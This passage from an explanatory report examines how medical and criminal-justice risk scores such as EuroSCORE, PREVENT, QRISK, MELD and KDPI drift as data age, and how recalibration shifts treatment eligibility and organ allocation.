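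Earlier discharge could have had a similar effect, because the score counts only deaths in hospital. Nashef and colleagues checked this in hospitals that had data on survival at 30 days. Of 12,164 patients who went home alive, 79 (about 0.6%) had died by then. Sending people home sooner could move some deaths out of the count, but not enough to halve the death rate among people in their eighties.

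According to EuroSCORE's history, the improvement was partly due to measurement itself, and results improved most where hospitals monitored them most closely. Use of the score may therefore have helped make it out of date. But hospitals that monitor deaths closely probably differ in other ways too, so the pattern is weak evidence that monitoring caused the improvement.

Better care did not reduce every risk equally. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) let the weights in the risk formula change over time. The weight for urgency stayed fairly stable, but a weakly pumping heart and surgery on the aorta in the chest became less dangerous than the original formula implied. The general level of risk also changed.

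### Different operations, fuller records

The mix of operations changed too. Coronary bypass surgery on its own fell from 67.5% of operations at the start of the decade to 51.2% at the end. The original EuroSCORE handled the rest crudely, adding the same amount for most other operations, whether the surgeon repaired one valve or replaced three. UK death rates for 2003 in *Logistic, additive or historical* (Keogh, 2006) show how much variation in risk this missed.

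| Operation | Died in hospital | Died when combined with bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Mitral valve repair | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Aortic valve replacement | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Aortic and mitral valves | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Mitral valve replacement | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Mitral and tricuspid valves | 9.1% | 14% |

A score that adds the same amount of risk for each of these operations can be right on average for one mix of them and wrong for another. If most of the growth was in safer operations such as valve repair, the score would have overstated risk more each year even if surgical skill had not changed. The national totals do not show how much of the growing overstatement came from this change in mix.

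Record-keeping is the hardest cause to measure. Dong, Sinha and colleagues report in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* that the UK registry's cleaning rules generally treat a missing risk factor as absent. Under such a rule, a hospital's predicted deaths rise when staff fill in forms more completely, even if its patients are no sicker. Surgeons also have a motive to record every illness once their results are published. Nashef conceded in 2011 that "all models are subject to gaming" and that a surgeon could easily make a procedure look more serious than it was. Both practices would lower the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, but this doesn't prove that recording inflated the British figures.

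### Why almost every hospital looked good

In April 2006, the surgeons' professional society and the Healthcare Commission, then the health regulator in England, published death rates for heart surgery units and some individual surgeons. They used the logistic EuroSCORE to allow for how ill the patients were. Every unit and surgeon was within the acceptable limits. Later that year, Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues reported that the score predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in north-west England.

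The second finding makes the first much less reassuring. Suppose that in 2011 a hospital operated on 1,000 patients with the average predicted risk of 7.6%. The score would predict 76 deaths, but a typical hospital would have had 28. A hospital with 56 deaths, twice the typical number, would have a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.74 and seem to be doing 26% better than expected.

If a score overstates risk equally for every hospital, comparing hospitals with one another would still expose a poor performer, but an uneven error can make the comparison unfair. Keogh, then president of the surgeons' society, argued that the score was no longer robust enough to compare individual surgeons, because they specialise far more than whole units do. The score adds the same risk for the operation whether a surgeon mostly repairs mitral valves or does double valve replacements with bypass grafts.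 Halving the predictions, which Keogh considered and rejected, would not correct that unfairness.

Keogh also explained why the society had used a score that already showed signs of drift in 2003. It was the only validated European model, most British units used it, and they had agreed to it before anyone merged the national data. Switching to an American model would have meant paying for proprietary software or changing what hospitals recorded.

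### What patients hear

An inflated score can also deter patients from having an operation, or lead a surgeon to refuse to operate. Nashef and colleagues advised surgeons to multiply the predicted risk by their own unit's observed-to-expected ratio before quoting it. If the predicted risk is 20% and the unit's ratio is 0.5, the surgeon would quote 10%.

The same correction applies to rules about who may have an experimental treatment. A unit might offer the treatment only to people whose risk from standard surgery is above 20%. With a ratio of 0.5, a patient would need a score above 40% to qualify. Without the correction, the unit would give the treatment to people whose risk from standard surgery is little more than 10%.

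A unit's ratio is a rough guide, though. Nashef and colleagues wanted it based on at least a year's operations, and even then it may depend on only a few dozen deaths. Using it also means assuming that the score is wrong by the same proportion for low-risk and high-risk patients.

### EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands and Britain

EuroSCORE's developers collected new data over 12 weeks in the summer of 2010 from 22,381 patients in 154 hospitals across 43 countries. The old logistic formula predicted that 7.57% of them would die, and 3.9% did. EuroSCORE II, published in 2012, uses four classes for the extent of the operation and four levels of urgency. In the quarter of patients set aside for testing, it predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the old formula on the full data, so the update improved calibration far more than ranking.

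That test could not show how the new score's accuracy would change over time, because its patients came from the same 12 weeks. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tracked the score across 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of observed to expected deaths in each three-month period ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, so the score overstated deaths throughout, but the overstatement did not grow steadily. The patients changed a good deal over those years. For example, planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total.

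The overstatement therefore looks more like a poor fit from the start than like drift. Dutch patients died less often than those in the development sample (2.8% compared with 3.9%), even though more of them needed urgent surgery. The yearly figures also show that the size of the error differed between operations.

| Operation | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery alone | 1.5–1.6% | 1.0–1.1% |
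| Aortic valve surgery | 4.6–5.1% | 2.9–3.5% |
| Mitral valve surgery | 5.1–6.5% | 4.4–5.0% |
| Major aortic surgery | 8.9–11.4% | 7.0–8.4% |

Gaps in the records may have slightly raised the predicted risk of death. Doctors had not recorded a breathlessness grade for 30% of patients, and van Dijk and colleagues point out that a patient with no breathlessness may not get a grade. The team filled the gaps with estimates based on other patients, which could make patients without breathlessness appear to have some. The effect is probably small, since even the second-worst grade raises the odds of death by only about a third.

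*Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* found that the model predicted too few deaths at one Dutch centre, the opposite of the national result. The centre still preferred EuroSCORE II to the old score, except for emergency surgery.

Whether a score overstates or understates risk can also depend on which deaths are counted. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* (2026) re-estimated the formula for bypass surgery on 45,016 Dutch operations and tested it on 16,374 in Sweden, where it was better calibrated than the original. According to CTSNet's *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting*, the original tended to understate the risk for high-risk patients. This does not contradict the earlier Dutch findings, because the refit counted deaths over 120 days, while EuroSCORE II predicts only deaths before the patient leaves hospital.

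In Britain, EuroSCORE II seems to have come closer to the actual death rate. Dong and colleagues studied 227,087 operations from 2012 to 2019 and reported a mean score of 3% for survivors and 12% for patients who died. These figures imply an average prediction of a little over 3%, compared with an actual death rate of 2.76%.

### Did machine-learning models drift less?

Dong and colleagues also tested whether newer methods would lose less accuracy over time. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, using the same risk factors as EuroSCORE II, and then applied them unchanged to 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The models included an ordinary logistic regression, a neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost).

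| Model | AUC, 2017–19 | Approximate fall in AUC over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.835 | 0.01 |
| XGBoost | 0.834 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.819 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.813 | 0.04 |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.800 | 0.02 |

The tree methods ranked patients slightly better, but machine learning gave no general protection against drift. The neural network's ranking declined the fastest. Of the six scores, only logistic regression showed no clear decline in calibration. XGBoost remained first on a combined measure of accuracy, but its accuracy on that measure fell more between early 2017 and early 2019 than any other model's.

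These differences are less certain than the study's tiny p-values suggest. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the same patients and treated them almost as if they were 1,000 separate measurements, which makes small gaps look conclusive. Two years is also a short time, and all the models would perform worse if one winter's patients were harder to rank.

The study places EuroSCORE II far below the other models, mostly because of a calibration figure that cannot be right. The figure implies an average error of about 36 percentage points, but the mean predictions were within about one point of the actual death rate. The comparison of how well the models rank patients by risk is more believable, although it favours the five models trained on British patients.

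### Intensive care and national registries

Intensive care has a longer history of replacing its scores. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), an American system, combines age and chronic illness with the most abnormal readings from a patient's first day in the unit. Its second, third and fourth versions came out in 1985, 1991 and 2006. As with heart surgery, when death rates fall generally, an old version predicts too many deaths and makes the units that use it look better than they are. In the Silesian study described earlier, the score mainly needed a new intercept.

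Britain's Intensive Care National Audit & Research Centre (ICNARC) and its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand went further and built their own models. The Australasian model is called ANZROD (Australian and New Zealand Risk of Death). Both organisations fit their models to records that intensive care units already submit for audit, so the people who compare hospitals also have the data they need to notice a falling ratio and correct it.

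Heart surgeons could do the same. Keogh proposed separate British models for each type of operation, updated every year as New York State's registry was. The British records are large enough to support this. At the rate of the 2000s, hospitals in England and Wales would record as many operations in less than nine months as the EuroSCORE II developers gathered from 43 countries.

National data also make frequent checks possible. Van Dijk and colleagues chose three-month periods so that each would contain about 100 deaths, enough for a reasonably reliable test. The Netherlands has 16 heart surgery centres, so an average centre would need about four years to record that many deaths, and the score might have drifted again by then.

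However, having a registry does not guarantee frequent updates. The US Society of Thoracic Surgeons runs a national database, but Van Dijk and colleagues note that it introduced its short-term risk score in 2008 and updated it in 2018, about the same interval as between the first two versions of EuroSCORE.

Regular updating also has a drawback. If statisticians reset a score every year so that the average hospital has a ratio of 1, the ratio shows only how a hospital compares with its peers that year. Deaths could rise across the whole country and the average would still be 1. An old, unchanged score is a poor guide to a patient's risk, but it is useful for measuring long-term progress. Nashef and colleagues used one to find that risk-adjusted deaths had fallen by nearly half since 1995.

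EuroSCORE's next update is long overdue. Nashef and colleagues wrote in 2012 that work on a third version had begun, with plans to collect data continuously from selected hospitals. About ten years later, EuroSCORE's website said the model "again needs recalibration" and invited hospitals to contribute data. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, describes EuroSCORE 3 as recently developed. But in July 2026 the EuroSCORE home page still listed it as coming and offered the 2012 formula as the current calculator.

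## What happens to people near a cut-off when a health score is updated?

Updating a health score can make some people eligible for a treatment and others ineligible, even if nobody's health has changed. Hospital mortality scores are mostly used to compare hospitals and advise patients, but scores for heart disease and transplants are used directly in rules about who gets a drug or an organ. In the United States, new heart disease equations roughly halved many people's predicted risk. At the old cut-off, about 14 million fewer adults would have qualified for cholesterol-lowering statins. Guideline writers then lowered the cut-offs and added a rule based on 30-year risk, which made millions of younger adults eligible. Transplant programmes cannot adjust as easily, because the supply of organs is limited and moving one patient up the list moves another down.

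### Three generations of American heart equations

The Framingham Risk Score dates from 1998 and came from a long-running study of a Massachusetts town. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* explains that the score's data came only from white people and that it predicted only coronary heart disease. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) replaced it with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The AHA introduced their successor, PREVENT, in 2023.

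| | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| People used to fit the formula | About 24,600, from five research studies | More than 3 million, mostly from medical records |
| Main ten-year outcome | Heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease | The same, with heart failure as a further outcome |
| Race | Separate equations for Black and white adults | Not used |
| Kidney function | Not used | Used |
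| Ages | 40–79 | 30–79 |
| 30-year risk | No | Yes, for ages 30–59 |

The data behind the Pooled Cohort Equations ran from the 1980s to the 2000s, according to researchers quoted by Healio (2024). In the first outside test, in 2014, the predictions were accurate for people with a risk below 7.5%, the cut-off for recommending a statin, but too high for people above it.

PREVENT's developers later tested both sets of equations on data they had not used to fit PREVENT. Khan (2026) reports the results in *The Heart of Prevention*.

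| | C-index, women | C-index, men | Calibration slope, women | Calibration slope, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.772 | 0.733 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| PREVENT | 0.774 | 0.736 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

PREVENT and the older equations rank people almost equally well. But with the older equations, each extra percentage point of predicted risk corresponded to only about half a point of observed risk. Khan led PREVENT's development, so outside evidence matters. Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, compared the two in 298,276 patients and also found that the older equations substantially overstated risk in every racial and ethnic group.

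Statin treatment explains part of the Pooled Cohort Equations' overstatement of risk. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 Californians who were not taking statins at the start. Among people with a Pooled Cohort risk of 7.5% to 10%, the average prediction was 8.7%, but only 4.5% had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease within ten years. About half of all the patients filled a statin prescription during that time. Among people in the same risk band who never filled one, the rate was 8.3%, close to the predicted 8.6%. PREVENT predicted too few events for people without statins.

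Lee and colleagues conclude that the older equations better reflect a patient's risk without treatment, which is what a doctor wants to know when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. But their comparison probably exaggerates this advantage. Anyone who had a heart attack before starting a statin counted as untreated, while anyone who started in year six had to stay well for the first five years to count as treated. This raises the event rate in the untreated group and lowers it in the treated group.

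### The effect at an unchanged cut-off

*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied PREVENT to a national health survey before any guideline had adopted it, keeping the existing cut-offs. The number of adults taking statins or recommended to take them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. About 53% of adults aged 40 to 79 without cardiovascular disease would move to a lower risk category, and only 0.4% to a higher one. ACC's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024) summarises a separate analysis that put the loss at 17.3 million.

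Diao and colleagues also estimated how the lost prescriptions would affect health. Only about 40.5% of people who should take a statin under the guideline do so, so if 14.3 million fewer people were recommended one, about 5.8 million fewer would take it. If their typical ten-year risk is 5.3% and statins cut it by a quarter, there would be about 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Fewer blood pressure prescriptions would bring the total to 107,000. But lower statin use would also prevent about 57,800 new cases of diabetes, a known side effect of the drugs.

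These totals are large because so many people are near the cut-off. About 75 people would have to take a statin for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke.

### One patient under three rules

In that study, the people who would lose eligibility had a median age of 63 and a median ten-year risk of 10.4% under the Pooled Cohort Equations and 5.3% under PREVENT. Most were men. The table uses a man with these figures as its example.

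| Rule | His score | Cut-off | Statin recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 guideline, Pooled Cohort Equations | 10.4% | 7.5% | Yes |
| PREVENT with the 2018 cut-off | 5.3% | 7.5% | No, but his doctor may consider one |
| 2026 guideline, PREVENT | 5.3% | 5% | Yes |

His blood pressure, cholesterol and age are the same in every row, but the benefit he can expect from a statin differs. If his risk is 10.4%, a statin would prevent a heart attack or stroke in about one in 38 people like him. If it is 5.3%, the figure is one in 75. The 2026 guideline gives him the same advice as the 2018 one, but the expected benefit is half as large.

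Updating a risk score can change the advice given to people near a cut-off. According to ClinCalc's *PREVENT ASCVD Risk Calculator*, a Pooled Cohort risk of 7.5% corresponds to a PREVENT risk of 4.9% for men and 3.7% for women. Someone exactly at the old 7.5% cut-off therefore falls below the new one, into a band where, under the guideline, a statin is reasonable after discussion.

For some patients, the update doesn't affect the decision about treatment. A cardiologist writing in MDedge's *Did statin decision making just get harder* would decline a statin at a risk of either 4% or 8%, and describes others who would want every available treatment whatever their risk. The cut-off matters most to patients without strong views, who tend to follow the default.

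### How the guidelines reset the cut-offs

The blood pressure guideline changed first. For people with slightly high blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89), the old guideline recommended drugs at a Pooled Cohort risk of 10%. The 2025 guideline uses a PREVENT risk of 7.5% instead (AHA, *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management*, 2025). This version of PREVENT counts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, so a 7.5% risk in the blood pressure guideline covers more outcomes than a 7.5% risk in the old statin guideline.

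A woman with average risk factors reaches the new cut-off at age 68 and a man at 63, according to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*. The guideline also recommends drugs for people below the cut-off if their blood pressure is still high after three to six months of changes to diet and exercise. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite their earlier finding that the new score and cut-off together hardly changed how many people qualified.

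The March 2026 cholesterol guideline went further and lowered every risk band, as Khan and Eaton set out in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Band | 2018, Pooled Cohort Equations | 2026, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Usually no statin |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Statin reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Statin recommended |
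| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | High-intensity statin recommended |

The pocket version in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives two reasons for starting at 3%. In trials, statins did more good than harm for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more. A PREVENT cut-off of 3% also selects about as many adults as the old cut-off of 5% did. An analysis reported by HCPLive (2025) found that a PREVENT cut-off of 4% would select about as many people as the old 7.5%, so the second reason doesn't apply to the firm recommendation at 5%, which is stricter than the old 7.5%.

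In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the score from the effect of the cut-off. Switching to PREVENT at 7.5% removed 10.4 million adults from the firm recommendation, and lowering the cut-off to 5% added 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The number of men recommended statins fell by 3.5 million, while the number of women rose by 0.6 million. Many of the gains were among people aged 76 to 79, whom the old rule did not cover.

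When the count includes people for whom a statin is reasonable under the guideline, the total instead rose by 20.8 million. Most of the rise came from a new rule for adults aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk but a 30-year risk of at least 10%. Khan describes a 39-year-old man with obesity, raised blood pressure and a total cholesterol of 220. His ten-year risk is 1.7% and his 30-year risk is 11.8%. The old equations did not cover anyone under 40, but under the new guideline a statin is reasonable for him.

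Other estimates also show more people becoming eligible for statins. ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a rise of nearly 25 million. Spitz and colleagues found that eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults aged 30 to 79. They put the increase at only 11.2 million people, but their sample represented 77.8 million adults, less than half of the Americans in that age range, so their percentages are a better guide. In their study, 2.1% of adults lost eligibility; they were about 60 on average, and more than three-quarters were men.

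The 30-year rule is much harder to check than the ten-year one. Diao and colleagues point out that the national survey has no 30-year outcomes to compare with the predictions. Nobody will know until the 2050s how well the 30-year risks doctors calculate today match what happens to their patients, and by then treatment will probably have changed again.

### QRISK and the software problem

Britain's main heart score, QRISK, changes in smaller, more frequent steps. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from general practice records. Its owner, ClinRisk, usually updates it every April, according to NHS Health Check, a national programme of check-ups. A new version number marks a larger change in the risk factors.

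The first QRISK came out in 2007. GPnotebook's *QRISK* lists what later versions added. QRISK2, in 2008, added ethnic origin, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and kidney disease. QRISK3, in 2017, added migraine, corticosteroid use, lupus and other factors, and broadened the definition of kidney disease. It also includes severe mental illness, which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that writes clinical guidance for England, had asked the developers to consider. While QRISK2 added ethnicity, the American PREVENT equations removed race.

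NICE now recommends QRISK3, but its 2023 guidance allows QRISK2 until practice software is updated. EMIS, a major supplier of that software, had built QRISK2 into its system. In March 2023, it said it could keep providing QRISK2 until 2024 and had no date for QRISK3, according to PDA's *Potential loss of access to integrated QRISK tool* (2023). NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it had no update on when the built-in version would change. In October 2025, NICE removed its reference to the online QRISK3 calculator because clinicians should not use it for direct patient care, according to NICE's *Update information*. Any practice still running QRISK2 therefore could not rely on the online calculator as a substitute.

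Two patients with identical health can get different advice because their doctors use different software. NICE's cut-off is 10%. Suppose a woman with severe mental illness has a risk of 9% under QRISK2, which ignores her illness, and 11% under QRISK3. She would be above the cut-off only at a practice that uses QRISK3. People with the conditions that QRISK3 was meant to cover are the most exposed to this difference.

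Old cut-offs can also persist. In the same 2023 notice, the PDA, a pharmacists' association, told its members that a score above 20% counted as high risk, twice the cut-off NICE was using.

### MELD and the changing liver list

Since 2002, the United States has used the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) to decide who is offered a donated liver first. The score ranks patients by their risk of dying within about three months without a transplant. The original formula uses three blood tests:

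MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a patient's INR adds about 8 points whatever its starting value, while doubling bilirubin adds fewer than 3.

*The decreasing predictive power of MELD in an era of changing etiology* (Godfrey et al., 2019) used records of 120,156 people who joined the liver transplant waiting list between 2002 and 2016. MELD's C-index for predicting death within 90 days fell from 0.80 in 2003 to 0.70 in 2015. Over the same years, patients on the list became older and fewer of them had hepatitis C, which had been a leading cause of liver failure. *Estimation of Mortality on the Wait List* reports a similar fall, from 0.82 in 2000–2004 to 0.72 in 2011–2012, though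 it draws on the same national transplant data.

The change in causes of liver disease probably explains little of this. The share of patients with hepatitis C dropped from 35% to 22%, but MELD ranked risk only slightly more accurately among patients with the virus than among those without it, with C-indexes of 0.76 and 0.74. Even if everyone with hepatitis C had left the list, a gap that small could not produce a fall of 0.10. Other differences between recent and earlier patients may have mattered more, as may improvements in supportive care.

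Some decline seems likely, but its size is also in dispute. Kwong, Mannalithara and Kim (2019) objected in *Reply to* that the study's figures were inconsistent with earlier published estimates. Results depend heavily on how researchers treat people who leave the list. De Ferrante explains in *Revising MELD from calendar-time cross-sections with correction for selection bias* that the usual method takes the blood tests from the day a patient joins and stops following anyone who gets a transplant. It ignores later blood tests, even though a patient's condition can change quickly. When researchers developed the newest version of MELD, they reported C-indexes of about 0.87, far above 0.70.

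Mahmud and Goldberg (2019) add in *Declining predictive performance of the MELD* that deaths on the waiting list were falling over the same period. They suggest that transplant centres had started to use other information to decide who needed a liver most.

The United States has revised the formula twice. In 2016, it added sodium, because low sodium in the blood is also a sign of danger. In 2023, it adopted MELD 3.0, which adds albumin and the patient's sex and limits how many points creatinine can contribute. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function, so earlier versions gave them too few points. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, was still using the original formula when de Ferrante published research on revising it in 2024, so a patient's place in line could depend on whether the US or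 the Eurotransplant formula applied.

In its developers' tests, MELD 3.0 moved a net 8.8% of the people who died into a higher priority tier. But in a simulation of the whole system, it reduced deaths on the waiting list by less than 1%, from 7,850 to 7,788. Because the number of livers is limited, the revision mainly changes who gets one. The change may still be worth making if the old order was unfair to women, but it means some patients must wait longer.

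The effective cut-off can also move when the formula stays the same. Godfrey and colleagues found that liver patients' scores at transplant rose over the years. A patient whose score would have been high enough to get a liver in 2003 might have had to become sicker to get one in 2015.

### A kidney's percentile

The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) grades kidneys from deceased donors in the United States from 0% to 100%, and a lower score means a kidney is likely to last longer. A formula first combines facts about the donor, such as age and medical history, into a raw risk of failure. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, divides this risk by the median among donors from a reference year. A table then converts the result into a percentile among those donors.

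Suppose a kidney has a higher raw risk than 840 of every 1,000 donors in the reference year, so its index is 84%. The next year's donors are healthier, and an identical kidney has a higher raw risk than 870 of every 1,000, so its index is 87%, although it should last just as long. A patient must give additional consent to receive a kidney with an index above 85%, and doctors and patients may be more inclined to refuse it.

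OPTN policy requires a new reference population by 1 June each year. On 21 May 2025, the reference became all deceased donors whose kidneys were recovered for transplant in the United States in 2024, according to OPTN's *Annual Kidney Allocation Calculator Updates* (2025). OPTN says the effect is small because donors change only slightly from year to year, but two identical kidneys donated a few days apart, one before the update and one after, could receive different indexes.

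Changing the formula can move the percentiles more. OPTN's April 2024 *KDRI to KDPI Mapping Table* placed scaled risks of up to 0.641 at 10% or better. A second table that September used the same 2023 donors but put the limit at 0.690, most likely because the formula had changed. Robinson (2024) reports in *OPTN Will Remove Race From Kidney Donor Profile Index* that OPTN had decided that summer to stop counting a donor's Black race as a sign of a worse kidney. The change improved the grade of some kidneys that surgeons might otherwise have rejected.

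### Stable or accurate?

One argument for leaving a score unchanged is fairness between people assessed at different times. If two people have the same recorded facts, it seems arbitrary to treat only one of them because a new formula came out between their appointments. The problem is worse on a waiting list, where a patient may lose a place they had planned around to someone else when the score is revised. A stable score also lets researchers compare one year with another and spares hospitals the cost of changing software. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease prevention*, a proposed measure of how many people have had a risk assessment, makes a similar trade-off by counting QRISK, QRISK2 and QRISK3 results alike.

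A score that is left unchanged is fair in that it treats people with the same recorded facts alike, but people with the same true risk can get different treatment if the score's errors vary between groups. The Pooled Cohort Equations tend to overstate risk more for men than for women, so a man could qualify for a statin at a lower true risk than a woman. An inaccurate score can also mislead patients who are deciding whether a drug is worth taking every day, for example by putting their risk at 10% when it is 5%.

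An update can introduce new errors. In the developers' tests, PREVENT understated risk more for Black adults than for white adults, with calibration slopes of 1.26 and 1.06. The older equations had larger errors for both groups, but they overstated risk, which favored more treatment. Under the firm 2026 recommendation, the share of Black adults taking statins or recommended to take them fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Diao and colleagues want health systems to monitor the effects because Black Americans already have higher death rates from heart disease and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

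Much of the disagreement over statins is about what the old 7.5% cut-off meant. If it was the true risk at which the drugs become worthwhile, the millions of people PREVENT now places below it were below it all along and should lose their recommendation. The AHA allowed for this reading in its statement on PREVENT, saying that doctors could use the new risks within the existing guidelines. If experts instead accepted 7.5% because of the people it selected under the old equations, continuing to treat those people requires a lower cut-off, because many of them had a true risk nearer 4%. Trial evidence of benefit from 3% upwards favours the lower cut-off, but it doesn't show how many people should take a daily pill for a small gain.

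Organ allocation, however, depends on how patients rank against each other, as do places on a prison treatment programme. A MELD score that overstated everyone's risk equally would therefore give little reason to change the list. An error in the ranking is far more serious, because a liver that should have gone to one patient goes to another.

Small, regular updates make the conflict easier to manage. QRISK's yearly revisions and OPTN's June deadline move fewer people across a cut-off at once than a replacement after ten years would, and a fixed date makes it harder to time a change for someone's benefit. Over a decade, just as many people may cross the cut-off, but fewer will have spent years on the wrong side because of an outdated number.

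## How often were scores recalibrated, and who made it happen?

Researchers tested most of these scores on newer cases at least once, but agencies changed them much less often. Several were still in use when the data behind them were 16 to 22 years old. A test affects the next person scored only if someone then changes the formula, the norms or the cut-off. The table therefore lists tests and changes separately, with justice tools first, then child welfare and health.

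| Tool | Data behind it | First use | Known tests on newer cases | Known changes | What prompted the changes | Age of data at latest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient Factor Score | People released in 1970 | 1973 | Releases of 1976, 1978 and 1987; people sentenced in 1992 | 1977, 1981, 1995, 1998 | The parole board's own research; ageing prisoners | 56 years for the surviving original items (2026) |
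| OGRS3 | Early 2002 | Late 2000s | People from 2018 | None; OGRS4 never went into practice | – | 22 years (2024) |
| OSP/C | Early 2000s | 2021 | Men from 2018 | Offences covered, 2024 | New online offences | About 20 years (2024) |
| Static-99 and Static-99R | Samples from before 1999 | 1999 | Many, including 23 samples combined in 2012 | Age item and rates, 2009; rates, 2016 and 2021 | Lower rates in newer samples | At least 22 years for most items (2021) |
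| New York City release assessment, 2003 version | 2001 arrests (validation) | 2003 | 2007 check; 2014 arrests | None until its replacement in 2019 | The city's wish for newer data | 18 years (2019) |
| New York City release assessment, 2019 version | 2009–13 arrests | 2019 | 2014 arrests, before launch | None known | – | 12 years (2025) |
| PATTERN (US federal prisons) | People released from late 2008 to 2013 | 2020 | Releases up to September 2019 | Scoring fixes, 2021; weights and cut-offs, 2022 | Errors found in a compulsory review; racial disparities | 12 years (2026) |
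| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Reports from 2010–14 (Version 2) | 2016 | Two Stanford evaluations | 2018, 2019 | Changed input records; doubts about one of its models | At least 7 years (2026, if Version 3 is still in use) |
| EuroSCORE | Late 1995 | 1999 | National records from 2001–11, among others | Logistic version, 2003; replaced 2012 | Wider access to computers; overstated deaths | 16 years (2012) |
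| EuroSCORE II | Summer 2010 | 2012 | Dutch and British records | None by July 2026 | – | 16 years (2026) |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 1980s to 2000s | 2013 | 2014 and later | None; guidelines switched to PREVENT in 2025–26 | Overstated risk | At least 16 years (2026) |
| QRISK | General practice records | 2007 | Two million patients, among others | Usually every April; new versions in 2008 and 2017 | The owner's calendar; new risk factors | Unclear |
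| MELD | 1990s | 2002 | Waiting-list records from 2002–16 | 2016 and 2023, in the US only | Missing danger signs; unfairness to women | At least 24 years (Eurotransplant, 2024) |

Some new versions were built on old data. The logistic EuroSCORE reused the 1995 data, and PATTERN's 2022 weights came from corrected records of people who had left prison by 2013.

Evidence of a problem could also take years to have any effect. EuroSCORE's replacement came nine years after the first signs of drift in Britain, and the American cholesterol guideline kept the Pooled Cohort Equations for 12 years after an outside test showed that they overstated risk.

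### New York City's six questions

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, interviews nearly everyone the police hold until arraignment, the first court hearing. It then advises the judge on how likely the person is to return to court if released. From 2003 to 2019 it based this advice on six facts: whether the person had a working phone, a local address, a full-time job or course, someone coming to the arraignment, any earlier warrant for missing court, and any other open case. Scores ran from −13 to +12, and a higher score meant the person was more likely to return. The agency recommended release without bail for scores of 7 or more and advised against it for scores of 2 or less.

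In *CJAs New Release-Recommendation System*, Siddiqi (2004) tested the scheme on people arrested in 2001. In *Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, Siddiqi (2007) compared data from before and after the launch. The spread of scores and the rate of missed court dates in each category were consistent, so the agency had no reason to change the scheme.

A much larger analysis accompanied the replacement. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, applied the old scheme to about 70,600 arrests from 2014.

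| Advice under the 2003 scheme | Share of people | Missed court, among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 34.8% | 6.4% |
| Moderate risk | 18.8% | 11.1% |
| Not recommended | 46.4% | 20.0% |

The scheme still ranked people by their risk of missing court, though not very well, with an AUC of 0.67. All six facts were still related to missing court. An earlier warrant was the strongest predictor, and expecting someone at the arraignment was the weakest.

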